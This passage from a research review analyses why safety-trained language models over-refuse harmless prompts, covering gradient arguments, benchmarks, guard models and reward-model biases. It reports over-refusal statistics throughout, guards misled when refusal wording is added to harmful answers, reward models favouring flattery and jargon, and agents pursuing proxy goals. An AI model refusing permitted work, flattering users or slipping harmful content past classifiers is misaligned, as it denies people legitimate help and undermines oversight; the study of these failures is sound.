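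These results show that losing this signal can hurt training, but in that paper "gradient starvation" means that the reward gradient disappears for everything the model could have learned from the prompt, not that one feature crowds out another. Using fixed advantages as a remedy also wouldn't favour the intended feature. If all the answers are refusals triggered by an alarming word, each gets +1, which strengthens the refusal whatever caused it.

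### Why later tokens receive less gradient

The gradient can also disappear partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

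Changing only the opening of an answer can be enough to prevent most harmful responses. The Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. Starting its answers with "I cannot" reduced the rate to 16.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how such sentences usually continue.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation. Its training objective combines the expected harm of the model's answers with a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Each complete answer gets a harm score between 0 and 1.

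The proof uses h_t, the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Suppose the model is equally likely to start with "I" or "Sure". After "I" it usually refuses, so h_1 is 0.05, and after "Sure" it usually complies, so h_1 is 0.95. Before the first token, the expected harm is the average of these, so h_0 is 0.5. At every later token too, the current value equals the average of the possible next values, weighted by their probabilities. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

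The martingale property makes it possible to divide the uncertainty about harm exactly among the tokens. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change in expected harm:

I_t = E[(h_t − h_(t−1))²]

These values add up to the total variance of the harm score. In the example, the first token changes the expected harm by 0.45 in either direction, so I_1 is about 0.20. If every finished answer scores either 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.25, and the first token accounts for 81% of it.

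Young then proves that position t contributes the following covariance to the gradient of expected harm, averaged over the possible earlier tokens:

Cov(h_t, ∇ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

A covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If one possible next token leads to much more harm than another, changing their probabilities changes the expected harm, and the covariance can be large. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. For example, once the model has committed to refusing, it may not matter whether it writes "cannot" or "can't". More generally, the size of the contribution is at most proportional to the square root of I_t.

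The harm horizon is the earliest position at which the tokens so far fully determine the harm score. Nothing the model writes after that position affects the score, so the harm gradient there is exactly zero, and more training on the same objective can't make it nonzero.

To restore a gradient, Young adds a recovery penalty to the objective. The trainer chooses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection of partial answers that includes harmful ones. At each position t, the penalty is

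μγ^(t−1) × (1 − probability of a recovery token)

where μ sets its strength and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions. Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution raises the log-odds of a recovery token by exactly μγ^(t−1). If the base model gives recovery tokens a probability of 1%, then μ = 5 and γ = 1 raise it to 60% at every such position. With γ = 0.95, the probability at position 50 would be only 1.5%. Stronger penalties take the model further from its base version and may cost it some fluency or knowledge. Young also acknowledges that stopping partway can sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

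An exact harm horizon is unlikely in practice, because a model nearly always has some chance of changing course, and a set of instructions may become more harmful with each step. The limit based on I_t is more realistic, since it only requires later tokens to have little effect on harm. Training on the opening can still change later tokens, because the same parameters produce every token. Young shows that any such change beyond the horizon has no relation to the harm score. Young suggests testing this by measuring whether safety-trained models become more likely to recover at late positions, but doesn't run the test.

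The proof also assumes that the model learns from answers it writes itself. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed answers, so they need a separate explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives one based on how predictable the later tokens are. It calls a base model autoregressively consistent if, beyond some point in an answer, the model already gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The output probabilities there hardly respond to changes in the logits, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient of either loss. The paper proves that this remains true during training if the steps are small and few enough, so training mainly changes the probabilities of the early tokens.

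Their measurements support this only in part. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, which leaves the factor 1 − p at around 0.5 as well. For example, if the first 5 tokens of a 100-token refusal each have a probability of 0.1 and the other 95 each have a probability of 0.5, then 1 − p adds up to 4.5 for the opening and 47.5 for the rest, so the later tokens aren't short of gradient. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be said in many ways. That is reasonable, and it suggests that the gradient from later tokens mostly affects wording. But the theorem needs probabilities close to 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to these models.

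Qi and colleagues had a simpler explanation. People rarely write training examples that begin with harmful content and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning to learn from. When they added training answers that switched from harmful content to a refusal, the safety-trained model differed from its base version later in its responses too. Young's recovery penalty gives a theoretical reason to expect such data to work.

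### A missing gradient doesn't imply a proxy

Identical rewards within GRPO groups and a small harm gradient on later tokens are not evidence that a proxy has crowded out the intended feature, because a model that judged harm perfectly would produce both. It would refuse every harmful prompt, so all the responses in a group would get the same reward. It would also settle whether to refuse in its first few tokens, which would leave little harm gradient for the later ones.

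The gradient vanishes at late token positions because the outcome is already decided, whichever feature decided it. When all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the reward gradient vanishes for every feature, including any proxy. Starvation is the claim that training reached that state through a proxy. A log of gradient sizes would look much the same whether the model had learned to judge harm or only to spot alarming words.

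Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. The recovery penalty provides gradient at later positions, but it rewards recovery tokens regardless of what triggers them. A model could learn to stop partway through a harmful answer when it has just written an alarming word, but continue when the same content is in milder language.

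## Do models trained to refuse respond to harmful intent or to surface cues?

Researchers can't determine what a model has learned from gradient sizes, so they have studied its behaviour. They give a safety-trained model prompts that contain either a surface cue or harmful intent, but not both, and count how often it refuses.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmful prompts differ from a harmless one by only a few words, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%, so much of the over-refusal came from the system prompt rather than the training.

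Röttger and colleagues attributed refusals of safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. But some of Llama 2's answers show that it relied on alarming words as a proxy for harm even when it had interpreted them correctly. Asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, it declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed ways to pass the time. It also fully or partly refused all 25 prompts that put an alarming word in a safe context, such as a video game, though it mostly recognised the context.

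*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested over-refusal on a much larger scale. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked risky, and three other models voted on which were really harmless, leaving 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Models that rely on alarming words would produce this pattern, but so would models that judge intent imperfectly and differ in how cautious they are when unsure.

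The benchmark's hard subset has about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it partly result from how Cui and colleagues chose the prompts. The subset probably also contains a disproportionate share of harmful prompts that the vote failed to filter out.

Recent models refuse few of the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless prompts. Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

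Developers report progress too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas its usage policy covers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. The experiments in the rest of this section used much smaller open models and at most a few thousand safety examples. They show the effects of simple safety fine-tuning, and the largest developers evidently correct many of those effects.

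### Refusals that follow the training data

Benchmarks show that models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they don't show where the cues came from. To find out, Xue and colleagues built their test prompts from the harmful training prompts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each prompt and then rewrite it, changing only what it had to in order to remove the harm. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. This procedure produced the earlier example of a request to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely.

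They then moved each trigger further from its source. The first rewrite kept all the content and changed the wording. The second could drop one detail, and the third could drop several. The filing-cabinet trigger ended up as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. They tested all of these on the version of Llama 3 without refusals, before and after safety fine-tuning:

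| Harmless prompt | Refused before fine-tuning | Refused after training on refusals only | Refused after training on refusals and general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| May drop one detail | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| May drop several details | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

We can't learn much about cues from the model trained only on refusals, since it refused even the most distant rewrites almost every time. The last column is more informative, because that model had also trained on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. It refused less often as the prompts moved away from the harmful originals. Rewording the prompts barely changed its refusal rate, but removing details lowered it a lot. So the model seems to have responded more to what the prompts were about, such as offices, cabinets and documents,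 than to particular words.

Xue and colleagues also compared internal activations in a Llama 2 model. The ordinary user prompts that the model refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered were. This is weak evidence that the triggers caused the refusals, because they measured similarity at the last token of the prompt, where the activations already help determine how the answer will begin. Any two prompts the model is about to refuse may have similar activations at that point.

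The stronger evidence comes from changing the harmless half of the training data. As described earlier, refusals of school maths problems nearly disappeared when 248 answered triggers replaced the general instructions. Since the two sets differ in size and style as well as in similarity to the harmful prompts, that comparison can't show which difference mattered. But Xue and colleagues also trained on the more distant rewrites of the same triggers:

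| Harmless training data | Ordinary user prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Rewrites that may drop one detail | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Rewrites that may drop several details | 60.3% | 4.2% |
| General instructions | 57.2% | 1.4% |

The benefit mostly disappeared when the harmless examples were less similar to the harmful ones, so the close match was responsible for it. However, the model trained on the closest matches failed to refuse more harmful prompts than the other models did.

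Matched data helped least on the prompts that most resembled harmful ones. On OR-Bench's hard subset, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, compared with 16.8% before any safety training. If the model had simply learned that the trigger phrases were safe, the gains should have been largest on look-alikes and smallest on maths. A possible explanation is that a model trained on harmful prompts and general instructions can tell the two sets apart by almost anything, including length and style, and so may refuse a maths problem. Matched prompts remove most of those differences but leave the difference in intent, which the model learned only partly.

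The training method also affected which prompts the model refused. With reinforcement learning and the same general instructions, the Llama 3 model refused none of the maths problems but still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. In this setup, the blanket refusal of unrelated prompts therefore seems specific to supervised fine-tuning, while the model refused look-alikes under both methods.

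Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Cui and colleagues checked this method on two models, and its results differed from GPT-4's judgement by only 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points. The method would miss refusals worded differently, and it doesn't show whether an answer without those phrases is useful or harmful.

### A cue unrelated to harm

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can come to rely on a word with no connection to the crimes in the training set, whereas filing cabinets and fake reviews have at least some. The paper studied vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. In a widely used safety dataset for these models, one word opened over 80% of the harmless queries, and another occurred only in harmful ones.

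A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model fine-tuned on a mix that included this dataset refused 4.48% of a set of harmless queries, but 91.76% when the researchers reworded them to start with the opening word of the harmful ones. The original model refused 0.36% of both versions, so the rewording increased refusals only in the model with safety training. Hiding the opening word made the fine-tuned model less likely to refuse. Its reliance on opening words also made its refusals of harmful queries less dependable.

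This is some of the clearest evidence of reliance on a proxy in safety training, because an ordinary opening word is unrelated to harm. The model may have learned the proxy simply because the word appeared only alongside refusals in the dataset, so it predicted refusal perfectly whenever it appeared.

Chen, Yao and colleagues propose replacing refusal examples with unlearning, which trains the model to lose its useful internal representations of harmful content. After the same rewording, the better of their two unlearned models refused only 7.56% of the harmless queries. But about 94% of its responses to harmful queries were irrelevant text, so it avoided linking particular words to refusal partly because it rarely refused at all.

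### How the wording of refusals affects over-refusal

The cues discussed so far were in the prompts, but *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept the prompts the same and changed the training answers. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. A typical safety answer opens with a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives reasons. They moved, removed or replaced the statement and kept the rest as close to the original as they could. Another language model judged the results, so a refusal didn't need to contain a stock phrase to count.

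| Training answers to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% |
| One of 15 different refusal statements, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |

None of these models complied with more than 6% of the prompts in either of two benchmarks of harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone still described the dangers instead of giving instructions, but it did explain how to blow up a balloon.

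Starting every answer to a harmful prompt with "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as starting with a refusal, although the phrase is friendly and has nothing to do with safety. The problem therefore seems to be that the answers all start the same way. With a fixed opening, the whole decision comes down to the first token or two, which a crude cue can determine. It is harder to produce reasons from a crude cue, particularly reasons that refer to the request. The model answered 80% of the harmless prompts when the reasons named the requested action, compared with 66% when they mentioned only "such a request".

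Kim and Kim also tested whether the statement ties refusals to particular words. They added it only to the training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256, so the other answers gave only reasons. They then tried 50 harmless prompts for each word.

| Word | Answered with no refusal statements in training | Answered with statements for this word | Answered with statements for another word |
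|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For "steal" and "shoot", the effect is fairly large and limited to the chosen word. "Money" has the biggest drop, but most of it appeared whichever word had the refusal statements. The drop for "kill" is three prompts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a stock refusal can become attached to a word, but the attachment is modest and varies a lot between words.

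These results are close to what gradient starvation would predict, because the loss on a fixed opening saturates quickly, while varied openings and specific reasons keep it high for longer. But Kim and Kim found the same pattern without any fine-tuning. They prompted base models with a few example conversations, two of which involved a harmful request. Llama answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the examples gave only reasons and 52% when they also included refusal statements.

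No weights changed in that test, so gradient starvation could not have caused the over-refusal. A model continuing a text may tend to reuse an opening that followed similar requests. Starvation might still add to the effect during fine-tuning, but the answers' wording can cause over-refusal without it.

### A direct claim of starvation in safety training

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that gradient starvation happens in safety training. The researchers used safety training with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer.

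A model trained to refuse may rely on two kinds of proxy. Word cues are alarming terms such as "exploit". Formatting cues come from the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a user's message and show the model where each turn begins. The template gap measures reliance on formatting as the difference between a model's safety scores with and without the template.

To find word cues, they hide one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much this changes the probability of a refusal that the model had written earlier. The token sensitivity score is

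TSS(i) = | average of [log p(refusal token | prompt with token i hidden) − log p(refusal token | full prompt)] |

The average covers only the tokens of the final refusal, and the reasoning before it stays fixed. If the refusal's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.4 and hiding "exploit" lowers it to −1.0, the word scores 0.6. Hiding "the" might lower the average only to −0.41, for a score of 0.01. Liu and colleagues repeat the measurement with no template, a basic template and a full template, then average the three scores.

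A high score doesn't prove that a word is a proxy. A model that judged intent perfectly would also react strongly to hiding "poison" in "how do I poison my neighbour", because the request might no longer be harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore treat high-scoring tokens only as candidates. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, and it misses any effect a word has through the reasoning, because the reasoning is held fixed.

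For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o receives up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens and writes a harmless prompt that uses them. The training data also includes these harmless prompts, paired with helpful answers. An added consistency loss is meant to reduce reliance on formatting. It rewards the model for giving the same safe answer when it processes the harmful prompt again without access to the template's tokens.

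### Three phases of training

The claim about starvation rests on a record of GRPO training without these additions. Liu and colleagues divide it into three phases:

| Training steps | What they observed | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Reward, over-refusal and template gap all rise | The model learns a formatting cue |
| 40–100 | Reward stays near its maximum, template gap narrows, over-refusal keeps rising | The model moves to word cues |
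| After 100 | Reward levels off near 1.0 and the size of the policy-gradient loss drops sharply | Gradient starvation |

The observations are consistent with the interpretation but don't establish it. Over-refusal may have risen between steps 40 and 100 because the model was learning to react to certain words, or because it was becoming more cautious about anything that resembled its training prompts. The order of learning also doesn't fit neatly with gradient starvation. The formatting cue had supposedly brought the reward close to its maximum by step 40, yet the model went on to learn a second cue. If the first cue didn't starve the second, it is less clear that the two together starved the intended feature.

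Reward saturation alone would make the gradient shrink after step 100, whatever feature the model uses. Liu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, so with right-or-wrong rewards, a 99% success rate would leave 96% of groups with identical rewards. In addition, they tracked the size of the loss rather than the size of its gradient. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the loss can be close to zero even when the gradient is large.

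With their additions, the reward stayed between about 0.85 and 0.95 and the loss shrank less. They take this as a sign that the model continued to refine its behaviour. But the extra harmless prompts also made the task harder, which produces more failures and more gradient whether or not starvation was the original problem.

### Word cues and formatting cues need separate fixes

The 7-billion-parameter model's results show the effect of each addition more clearly. Over-refusal here is the average rate on samples from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, and any answer with an unwarranted warning counts as an over-refusal.

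| Training | Safe on harmful prompts | Over-refusal | Template gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| GRPO with harmless prompts | 98.4% | 28.7% | 12.9 |
| GRPO with consistency loss | 99.3% | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| GRPO with both | 97.1% | 31.0% | 3.6 |

The harmless prompts removed most of the over-refusal but doubled the template gap. The consistency loss closed much of the gap and barely affected over-refusal. Supervised fine-tuning gave the same pattern, though the harmless prompts increased the gap by less, from 12.8 to 14.4 points. The two problems evidently have different causes, and a developer who measured only over-refusal would have missed the growing dependence on formatting. The full method also recovered about half of the loss GRPO had caused on maths, coding and knowledge tests.

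Liu and colleagues tested word cues more directly by pairing 150 harmful prompts with 150 harmless ones that contained the same sensitive words. The ordinary GRPO model handled 98.7% of the harmful prompts safely but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished the two sets. Their method reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 32.7%, while still handling 98.0% of the harmful prompts safely. This improvement is less surprising because GPT-4o wrote the harmless test prompts by the same procedure as the harmless training prompts.

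The comparison also has a problem like the one in the refusals-only experiment. Liu and colleagues describe no harmless prompts in the GRPO training data apart from those their method generates, so the plain GRPO model apparently trained on harmful prompts alone. It could have earned the full safety reward by refusing everything. It didn't go that far, since it still solved 91.8% of the problems on a difficult maths test, but its training gave no signal for when to stop refusing. Underspecification can therefore explain the over-refusal, and the extra harmless prompts would have fixed underspecification too.

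### Is the template a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues regard the template as a formatting shortcut for refusing. But the same template surrounds harmless requests, so a model can't use it to determine which requests to refuse. The template gap could instead mean that the model correctly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but only when the formatting indicates a conversation. That would still be a weakness, though a different one from treating formatting as a sign of harm.

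The ablation gives some support to this second reading. When Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts, the template became a worse predictor of refusal, because it now preceded helpful answers too. If the model had been using the template as a reason to refuse, the gap should have shrunk, but it doubled. They suggest that the model turned to formatting cues when word cues stopped working. Alternatively, a model that has to distinguish between requests may depend more on familiar formatting than one that refuses nearly everything.

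The gap was also small compared with the safety gain from GRPO. Without the template, the 7-billion-parameter model was safe on about 45% of harmful prompts before GRPO and 93% after it, so around nine-tenths of the gain remained.

Safety training doesn't always create the gap. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had a template gap of 13.8 points before any of the study's safety training, and GRPO left it at 13.5. The developer's earlier training may have included safety examples, but the three phases described above can't have caused this gap. In other models, safety training did widen the gap. GRPO raised it from −1.3 to 11.7 points in a 14-billion-parameter model, and supervised fine-tuning raised it from 6.3 to an average of 23.8 across three runs in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Part of such an increase is unavoidable, because a model that seldom refuses before safety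 training has little safety to lose when the template is removed.

### The mathematical argument for starvation

Liu and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model of how starvation would arise, which they call heuristic. It predicts a single number from the intent C and the cue S:

prediction = θ_C · C + θ_S · S

The cue hardly varies from one example to the next, while intent varies a great deal. They compare the two weights by the signal-to-noise ratio of their gradients, which is the squared average gradient divided by its variance. If e is the error signal, the ratio for the cue's weight is roughly

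(average of e)²/(variance of e)

The variance of C adds a large term to the denominator for the weight on intent. The weight on the cue therefore gets a steadier signal, and training adjusts that weight first.

In safety training, the target is nearly always the same refusal, so a model can learn to produce it from a nearly constant cue. Once the weight on that cue fits the target, the error vanishes, and so does the gradient for learning to recognise intent. In maths, the right answers differ between problems, so such a cue can't predict them and the error persists until the model learns to reason.

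The argument fails because the target is constant. If every training example calls for a refusal, the right answer doesn't depend on intent, so the data contain no signal about intent for the cue to crowd out. A cue that barely varies can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones either, so in this model it acts as a constant bias towards refusing. Gradient starvation involves competition between predictive features, but here neither feature needs to predict anything. The analysis instead describes how a model learns to refuse everything when its training data contain no requests it should answer.

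### What caused the reliance?

There is good evidence that small models rely on surface cues after simple safety fine-tuning. In *Safety Mirage*, changing how a harmless query began made the fine-tuned model refuse most of the time, but had no effect on the original model. The cues aren't always single words. Xue and colleagues' triggers still worked after being completely reworded, so removing a list of alarming words from the training data probably wouldn't be enough.

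After pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, these models could probably already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. In both Xue and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on between 200 and 250 well-chosen harmless prompts removed a large share of the over-refusal. That seems too few to teach a model what makes a request harmful, so the new examples more likely taught the models to act on a distinction they had already learned. The models may have kept refusing some of the closest look-alikes because they couldn't tell them from harmful requests.

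The success of the harmless prompts doesn't identify the cause either. These prompts correct underspecification by providing examples where the cue isn't sufficient for refusal. They also raise the loss, which would counteract starvation, and may offset a general tendency to refuse. None of these studies ran the comparisons that would separate these effects, such as removing the cue from the data or keeping it while preventing the gradient from fading.

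## Do reward models, safety classifiers and reinforcement learning settle on proxies too?

Fine-tuning can tie behaviours other than refusal to surface cues. In RLHF, if the reward model relies on a proxy, the language model is trained to optimise for that proxy. Safety classifiers and reinforcement learning agents can pick up proxies too. In any of these cases, if the training signal itself favoured the cue, gradient starvation isn't needed to explain why the model learned it.

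### What reward models like

By 2024, researchers had found that people's choices in preference datasets correlated with answer length and that preference models favoured flattering answers. The correlation with length doesn't show that length itself raises the score, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to vary one cue while keeping the rest of the answer the same. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the cue, and the researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each cue, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters,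 all trained on the same preference data.

The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer higher in 60.1%. Across all five cues, their rankings differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they differed over 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Lists produced the least disagreement, because people liked them too. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. If annotators are too fond of lists, as a developer may think, then the labels are a misspecified target that the reward model has learned correctly.

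Jargon is a better candidate for a real proxy. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, yet in the controlled pairs the reward models' scores favoured jargon far more than people did. A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, so the reward models learned to give higher scores partly for the jargon itself.

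Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. Their measurements probably exaggerate this, because they record which answer scored higher but not by how much. Suppose a reward model has learned only that jargon wins 54.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the answer with jargon scores 0.18 higher. Almost any real difference in quality would outweigh that margin, but if the two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model will pick the one with jargon every time. A preference that small can still affect a language model in training, especially under GRPO, which magnifies the differences between answers with nearly equal scores.

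Given the same numbers, starvation is unlikely. A reward model that scores both answers in every pair equally has an average loss of 0.69. Using lists as a cue reduces this to 0.64 on pairs where only one answer has a list, and using jargon barely reduces it. Neither cue separates anywhere near enough pairs to exhaust the gradient, which would require separating nearly all of them.

The four reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. But three general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75–85% of the time when used as judges, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human annotators with one of those models would bias the labels toward flattery.

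Similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a judge whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on 50%, only a little more often than the reward models did.

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained the reward models on pairs with the cue added to the rejected answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, which makes sense because a model that sees a cue only in rejected answers learns to penalise it rather than ignore it.

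### When a refusal makes an answer look safe

Safety classifiers, or guard models, are separate models that check the prompts a language model receives and the answers it writes. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that many guard models treat refusal wording as evidence that an answer is harmless, even when the rest of the answer is harmful.

The likely source is how developers build the training data. They often get harmless answers to harmful prompts from safety-trained models, which mostly refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them have the label "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) have the label "harmful".

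Feng and colleagues tested guards for the shortcut by adding refusal wording to 282 harmful answers while leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three phrasings turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, then repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

| Guard | Training data | Verdict flipped by refusal wording | Verdict flipped by other sentences |
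|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The control sentences show that the guards aren't confused by just any added text. In WildGuard, the effect grew as the wording expressed a refusal more completely, so the proxy isn't a single word. Guards from two other families, whose training data aren't public, had the same weakness to varying degrees. In the three families with a small and a large version, the small one failed 6 to 7.5 percentage points more often on average.

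This is strong evidence that the guards relied on a proxy. It is equally clear that they had learned something about harm, since only harmful answers they had originally caught could count as failures. WildGuardMix has no examples that combine a refusal with harmful content, so the correct verdict is underspecified when the two conflict. Gradient starvation would add little to this problem. A guard that confidently labels refusals as harmless gets almost no gradient from them, but ordinary refusals contain nothing harmful to learn from, and the guard still has to learn about harm from the answers that comply.

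The Aegis2 guards offer a small hint of competition between features. Their dataset includes 5,200 added safe answers, many of which explain the danger or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing. These additions contain no counterexamples to "refusals are safe", but they reduce the share of safe answers that use refusal wording, so a guard would have needed other features to recognise the rest. If that is why the Aegis2 guards were more robust, the refusal cue had been crowding out other features in the other guards. But the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, and nobody has trained the same guard on both kinds of data.

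Feng and colleagues' fix keeps the guard's weights frozen but uses optimisation to learn an on/off switch for each of the network's small components, its attention heads and neurons. The components left on must reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and those switched off must reproduce the mistaken verdicts when used instead. The researchers then permanently disable the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. They used 300 cases of mistaken verdicts for each guard.

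Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The fix also worked on other datasets and when the refusal wording appeared elsewhere in the answer, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before. So the guards could mostly judge the harmful content once the fix stopped the refusal wording from overriding it, much as refitting the last layer showed that image classifiers had learned to recognise birds.

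The altered guards had probably become somewhat more likely to label answers harmful, which may explain part of the improvement because it would make any "harmful" verdict harder to overturn. On the main test, they also caught 76.7% of the harmful answers that had no added wording, up from 71.6%, but their overall accuracy score (F1, which also penalises false alarms) fell slightly. This tendency can't explain most of the gain for WildGuard, whose failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9% while its F1 score rose.

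### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a proxy can be a goal. In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, and often ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

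Moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent the failure. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how much rarer such levels could be and still prevent it. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one.

Distinguishing levels may not be enough if they are rare. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always follows the proxy gets the best possible reward on the other 99% and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training never finds an exactly optimal agent, and if it can stop at any agent within 0.01 of the optimum, it can stop at this one. The paper proves more generally that some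 agent within the allowed shortfall pursues the proxy goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that shortfall. It does not prove that training will find such an agent.

They tested this in three small maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training set.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
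|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The tenfold difference between the two cheese games shows that the safe percentage depends on the proxy and the task, as it did for the grammatical features in Lovering and colleagues' experiments.

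### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative is to train most on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. Its regret on a level is

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent earns

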